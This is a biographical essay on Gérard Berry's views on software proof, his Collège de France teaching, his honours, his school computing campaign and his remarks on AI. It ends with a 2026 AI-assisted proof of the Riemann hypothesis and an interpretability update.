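In Berry's view, a program is a theorem rather than a machine, so it cannot break down. He likes to explain this with a story about the IRSN, the French institute for radiation protection and nuclear safety, which had asked him to assess the emergency shutdown systems of nuclear power stations. Its scientific council wanted to know the probability that a bug remained in the program. "Zero if there isn't one," Berry answered, "one if there is." The council objected that every breakdown has a probability, which can be neither zero nor one. Berry then asked for the probability that Pythagoras' theorem is true, and when they called the question idiotic, he told them it was the same as theirs.

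The joke reflects a real difference between software and machinery. Mechanical parts wear out, and engineers can estimate when. Software doesn't wear out, so an error that appears today has been there from the start. In his 1996 talk, Berry illustrated this with the first Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost that June about forty seconds after take-off. Its guidance units ran a program from Ariane 4 that kept storing the horizontal speed after launch, when it was no longer needed. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and the number became too large for its 16-bit memory slot. One unit shut itself down, and the other, running the same program, did the same within milliseconds. A spare part protects against wear because two parts seldom fail together, but a copy of a program contains the same bug as the original. Berry said that a hundred such rockets would all have exploded at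 the same point.

Even so, the council's question was reasonable. A coin that has landed under a cup is already heads or tails, but someone who can't see it can sensibly put the chance of heads at one half. Similarly, reliability engineers can use a probability to express their uncertainty about undiscovered faults. Pythagoras's theorem is a poor comparison because it has a proof. A program without a proof is closer to a conjecture, and mathematicians have more confidence in some conjectures than in others.

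Even a program that certainly contains a bug has a probability of failure, since it fails only on some inputs. The code that destroyed Ariane 5 had never overflowed on Ariane 4. If a shutdown system mishandled one emergency in ten thousand, its operators would want to know that failure rate.

Berry made a sounder argument in 1996, when he complained about people in industry who called their software "96% reliable". He said specialists could say nothing about the probability of bugs, because two stray characters can transform a program's behaviour, and added that this was true "in large part". This version still allows us to ask how likely bugs are, but it casts doubt on any figure given in answer, because passing a great many tests may reveal little about how a program will handle the next input.

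His alternative is proof. He says that the software of the driverless lines 1 and 14 of the Paris metro never needed testing because engineers had verified it mathematically. He also cites Xavier Leroy, a fellow professor at the Collège de France, who produced a C compiler with a proof that it contains no errors, while competing compilers still have many. Both descriptions are Berry's own, and the one about the metro is surprisingly absolute, since a proof about software does not show that the brakes and sensors work.

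A proof also covers only what someone has specified. Leroy's theorem guarantees that the machine code does what the C program does, so if the C program brakes a train too late, the machine code will too. Berry had seen an old specification for nuclear safety equipment which said that if many alarms arrived close together, the software should "react accordingly". Nobody can prove that a program satisfies such a requirement. On Ariane, the French space agency had ordered a check that no number could overflow, but the people responsible checked everything except the line that caused the failure. Berry reported that the inquiry advised looking at what a verification had covered, not only at whether it had taken place.

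Berry complains that nobody imposes this kind of discipline on carmakers. In 2019 he said that a modern car had about thirty computers and a hundred million lines of code, but none of the compulsory safety certification that aircraft need. Carmakers did have their own safety standard, ISO 26262, so his objection is best read as being about legal obligation. In his 2014 slides, he wrote that SCADE had not come to dominate the car industry because the industry was still too focused on cost. A law requiring certification for cars would have been very good for his former company, though he had left it ten years before he made the complaint.

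Certification would not answer the question he put to the IRSN either, because a certified program may still contain a bug. DO-178B governs how a company develops and checks its software but does not prescribe a particular method of verification. Its successor, DO-178C, provides for formal methods.

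## The Collège de France chairs, the honours and Berry's public positions

### Three chairs

Berry was still chief scientist of Esterel Technologies in March 2007 when the mathematician Pierre-Louis Lions called to offer him a year at the Collège de France. Berry told Schafer that a year there had been his dream. The Collège enrols no students and awards no degrees, and its professors cover subjects from mathematics to Egyptology. Berry described it to Communications of the ACM as a little like the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, except that its professors teach.

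An annual chair at the Collège lasts one year. A statutory chair is permanent, and its holder keeps it until retirement. Berry held two annual chairs and then a statutory one:

| Years | Chair | Course |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2008 | Technological innovation (Liliane Bettencourt), annual | Why and how the world becomes digital |
| 2009–2010 | Computer and digital sciences, annual | Thinking about, modelling and mastering computation |
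| 2012–2019 | Algorithms, machines and languages, statutory | A new subject each year |

The innovation chair went to pharmacy in its first year. Berry held it in the second and gave the Collège's first course on computing, which he aimed at the general public. The course led to many invitations to speak on the radio, which he enjoyed because the programmes were long enough not to be superficial.

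Inria then proposed an annual chair for the field, with Berry as its first holder. He thought it important that the title mention "digital sciences" as well as computing, because computing was changing other sciences. One of his guest speakers that year, Yves Frégnac, talked about computation in the cortex. In October 2010, according to Academia Europaea, Berry gave a series of lectures in English in Edinburgh.

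Berry's permanent chair began in September 2012. His inaugural lecture, in March 2013, was about time and events, in spoken language as well as in programs. Later courses were often more technical, such as one on Esterel "from A to Z".

### Judging researchers

From 2009 to 2012 Berry chaired Inria's evaluation commission, which runs the institute's recruitment competitions and promotions and manages the assessment of its teams. The Collège de France's English biography also lists him as Inria's "scientific director" in those years, which is probably a mistake. *Les inversions mentales de l’informatique* (Berry and Deshayes, 2011) gives his title as *directeur de recherche*, a senior research grade rather than a management post, as do Academia Europaea and a news item from the Collège itself (Collège de France, 2014). The Collège's English pages are automatic translations, which may explain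 the difference.

The number and quality of the candidates surprised Berry, and so did the pressure on young researchers to publish. In his medal speech of December 2014, he called this pressure unreasonable and said it was becoming common to publish even thin ideas as soon as researchers had them. He had already told Schafer that he was not sure authors still read their own papers.

He tried to make the commission value creativity, originality and vision above a crude count of publications and contracts, and give a candidate's potential at least as much weight as past results. He also wanted its members to read what was in an application and to treat writing software as an achievement. A serious compiler can take a team years and yield very few papers, so a researcher who builds one looks unproductive when judged by publication count.

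Reading applications properly also takes time, and the result depends on the reader's taste. Berry called evaluation a difficult art that tradition and fashion can distort as easily as numbers can, but he offered no evidence that the commission chose better than a count would have. His own career supports both sides. He could spend eight years on Milner's problem because nobody expected frequent papers, but the false conjectures in his thesis stood for decades because he never published it in a journal.

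Berry had a similar complaint about money. French research funding increasingly came through short-term calls for proposals, and he said more than 80% of the proposals failed. He thought this system tempted researchers to propose small steps, or even work they had already done, and companies to join projects for the public money rather than the research. He exempted European Research Council grants, which are large and leave researchers free. Berry had himself sat since 2010 on the board of the Agence nationale de la recherche, the French agency that runs many such calls.

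### HipHop

At the Collège, Berry also went back to designing languages. He and Manuel Serrano developed HipHop, which CNRS Images (2014) describes as a language for coordinating connected objects such as computers and telephones. Berry's example is a music player. A listener types "Miles Davis", and the program searches many websites for free recordings, popular songs and music by Davis's friends. The sites reply at different times, some are broken, and others send pictures or biographies, but the listener only wants good music without hearing the same piece twice.

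A companion language called Hop collects the replies, and every so often HipHop determines what to do with those that have arrived. The searches can therefore run at unpredictable speeds while the decisions follow Esterel's synchronous approach. Berry compares HipHop to the conductor of an orchestra whose musicians may join or leave during a performance. Esterel did not have to handle such changes, because the number of wings on a plane or wheels on a car is fixed.

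Berry says he began working on reactive programming for the Web and for music in 2013. He already had ties to IRCAM, where he had known musicians since the 1970s. He joined its scientific council in 2011 and was chairing it by 2019.

### Academies, prizes and the Gold Medal

The main honours, most of them from Academia Europaea's list, are these:

| Year | Honour |
|---|---|
| 1979 | CNRS bronze medal |
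| 1990 | Montpetit prize of the Académie des sciences |
| 1993 | Member of Academia Europaea |
| 1999 | Science and Defence prize |
| 2002 | Member of the Académie des sciences |
| 2005 | Member of the Académie des technologies; grand prize of the EADS Foundation |
| 2008 | Knight of the Ordre du mérite |
| 2012 | Knight of the Légion d'honneur |
| 2014 | CNRS Gold Medal |

Berry is also Regent of Deformatics at the Collège de 'Pataphysique, a society devoted to a mock science. He explains that informatics is the science of information and deformatics is the opposite.

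The CNRS Gold Medal, which dates from 1954, is the highest scientific award in France. According to the CNRS (2026), it rewards exceptional careers that have contributed remarkably to the vitality and reputation of French research. The Collège de France's *Prof. Gérard Berry, CNRS Gold Medal 2014* (2014) reported Berry's award on 24 September, and the ceremony took place at the Sorbonne on 17 December.

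Berry was the second computer scientist to receive the CNRS gold medal, as the Société informatique de France pointed out. The first was Jacques Stern in 2006. The 2025 medal went to Stéphane Mallat, who works in both mathematics and computer science, judging by the title of CNRS's *Between mathematics and computer science* (2025). Two or three computer scientists have therefore received the medal in more than seventy years, depending on whether Mallat is counted. Berry said that he and his colleagues saw his medal as recognition for computer science as much as for him. He addressed his speech to the education minister, among others, and ended it with a plea about schools.

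### Computing in schools

Berry's mother taught mathematics, and he taught for a long time in a Montessori school. He first taught meteorology to nine- to twelve-year-olds, then computing. The school later "promoted" him, as he put it, to the six- to nine-year-olds, who were harder to teach. He told Schafer that this helped him prepare his lectures at the Collège, because small children are more demanding than adults.

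His campaign to teach computing in all schools began much earlier. In 1983 he and Maurice Nivat gave Laurent Fabius, then research minister, a report on its urgency. *Lycées*, the French upper secondary schools, had offered optional programming lessons since 1981. The government also spent heavily on the *Informatique pour tous* ("computing for all") plan, but Berry considers it a bitter failure because many of the machines stayed in cupboards. In 1999, just as computing was taking off, the government abolished the optional lessons. Schools later taught pupils to use computers and the Internet, and awarded a certificate at the end. Berry closed his first inaugural lecture at the Collège by saying that French education was resolutely entering the twentieth century.

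Berry argues that using computers, understanding them and building them are different activities, and that a country which teaches only the first will depend on foreign technology. In 2014 he said that if France had treated physics, chemistry and biology this way, it would have had neither Airbus nor high-speed trains.

In 2019, a biology teacher asked Berry whether digital technology was really good for learning, since some parents in Silicon Valley were said to prefer schools without screens. He replied in *Compléments et réponses aux questions* (Berry, 2019) that this concerned the use of computers to teach subjects other than computing, about which he claimed little competence. He doubted that tablets were useful without excellent software. Pupils can learn the basic ideas of computing without any machine, and he was fond of such "unplugged" lessons.

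A computing option returned in 2012 for pupils in the final year of the scientific stream, and more than 40,000 had taken it by the end of 2014. In 2013 Berry and Gilles Dowek led an Académie des sciences report whose title warned that it was urgent to stop waiting. Berry said in 2019 that it was much the same as the 1983 report and that absolutely nothing had happened in the thirty years between them. This is an exaggeration, since *lycées* had offered programming for about half of that time and the new option was already running when the report came out. But there had been no option for thirteen years, during which the Web became part of daily life.

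Computing became a full *lycée* subject in 2019 (Berry, 2022, *Algorithmes, machines et langages*). All pupils take a general course in the first year and can choose a specialist one in the last two. Berry co-led the writing of both programmes. The general course is called "digital sciences and technology", and he complained that the education ministry treated the word *informatique* ("computing") as if it were obscene.

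He was more worried about the teachers. The new courses needed about 9,000, and in February 2019 he doubted that France could train so many by September. He feared that schools would divide the general course among staff who knew only their own part of it, with art teachers taking digital photography, for example, though the course was meant to show that the same ideas about algorithms apply to photographs, maps and everything else. Pupils also had to drop an option before their final year, and teachers might advise the best pupils to keep mathematics and physics.

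Few girls chose computing. In his medal speech, Berry said he had met young women whose *lycée* had told them computing was not a job for a woman, and that one of them had believed it and given up. In 2019 he thought the problem was as bad as ever.

### The last course

In his last year of teaching, 2018–2019, Berry returned to a general audience with a course called "Where is computing going?" He thought the public still had little idea of what computing was, and that the media did not help because they all concentrated on one subject at a time, first 3D printing and then deep learning.

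His main theme was that information does not behave like matter or energy, so people have to reverse some of their habits of thought. He had made the same case in his 2011 talk with Christophe Deshayes. His favourite example was the camera, which he said had become a set of algorithms with a lens in front. A wide-angle lens bends straight lines, and opticians spent more than a century designing complicated lenses to reduce the effect. Software can now straighten the lines after the picture is taken. It corrects the simple distortion of a cheap lens more easily than the slight, irregular distortion of an expensive one, so the cheap lens may be the better choice.

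The course also covered bugs and security. Berry explained that a date of birth makes a bad password because a hundred years contain fewer than 40,000 dates, and a computer can try them all very quickly. He said a good password is long and random, and recognisable because nobody can remember it. He recommended software that stores such passwords, so the user has to know only one.

### Artificial intelligence

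Berry called the computer "completely stupid" in the Communications of the ACM interview that followed his Gold Medal award in September 2014. He was talking about programming, not AI. He had once played a robot in a classroom and asked the children to steer him across the room with very simple commands. One told him to lift his left leg, and he did. Another told him to lift his right leg, and he fell on the floor. He said a computer has no common sense to protect it from a bad order, and is the opposite of a child, who is clever, slow and not very exact.

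By 2019 he was also speaking about machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples instead of following rules written by a person. He gave his fullest statement at a management seminar in Paris on 17 April 2019. The available record of his views on AI ends that month, more than three years before ChatGPT was released.

At the seminar Berry said he preferred to speak of a new focus on data rather than of artificial intelligence. He had complained in his course that people credited AI with miracles and dangers that had little to do with the reality, though he agreed that the reality was impressive. "Data" is a fair word for much of what goes into training a model, but it describes little of what the model can then do. It also does not fit very well with one of Berry's own examples, the go program AlphaGo Zero, which began with only the rules of the board game and mastered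 it by learning from its own mistakes.

He used that example to answer a member of the audience who doubted that machines, lacking imagination and emotion, could replace human drivers. Berry thought people were rather bad at driving. He said that braking well requires braking each wheel differently, which would take four pedals, and a driver has only two legs. Linguists had once said that machines would never translate properly, and go had seemed out of reach, so he thought it very imprudent to call anything impossible. But he added that a go player can lose and start again, which life does not allow, and that human beings are good at inventing things but often mediocre at everything else.

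Berry's warning against the word "impossible" has held up better than his confidence in human invention. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

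Berry had also said in April 2019 that AI was still very far from real intelligence. That view is no longer tenable if intelligence includes finding new mathematics. Alpöge guided the approach to the proof, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Berry never said what would count as real intelligence, so he could still fall back on his much smaller claim that humour might resist computers longest.

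The "completely stupid" computer also had a part in the proof. Systems like Claude are fast, but they make mistakes, so they are not exact in Berry's sense. The exactness came from Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step by fixed rules. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof ran to 17 million lines. Yves Bertot had explained how this works with Coq, a similar tool, as a guest speaker at a lecture Berry gave in Bordeaux in December 2018. Nobody could write out every detail of such a proof by hand, and confidence in it rests on the small program that checks it.

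Berry also said that scientists had only a very vague idea of why and how deep learning works. In his February lecture he had compared it with SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. In theory the hardest cases should take an exponentially long time, yet modern programs solve huge practical ones, and nobody really knows why. Berry did not think this was a reason to stop, since engineers had built engines and circuits before they had a full theory of them, and the theory of ordinary programs had also taken a long time to develop.

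This attitude is more relaxed than the one he took to aircraft and nuclear software, where he wanted proof. The two attitudes conflict in self-driving cars. A proof needs an exact specification, and engineers use machine learning to recognise pedestrians because nobody can specify exactly what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Berry defended self-driving cars in the same talk in which he complained that carmakers escaped certification, but he did not explain how anyone would certify the parts that use machine learning.

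Researchers have learned enough about neural networks since 2019 that "very vague" is now too strong, but even the people who build these systems still cannot fully explain how they work. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported in December that Anthropic's team for studying the inside of its models was moving away from seeking a complete explanation, which had proved difficult, towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team can turn some of a model's internal activity into readable text. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on this method, though the team does not consider it reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
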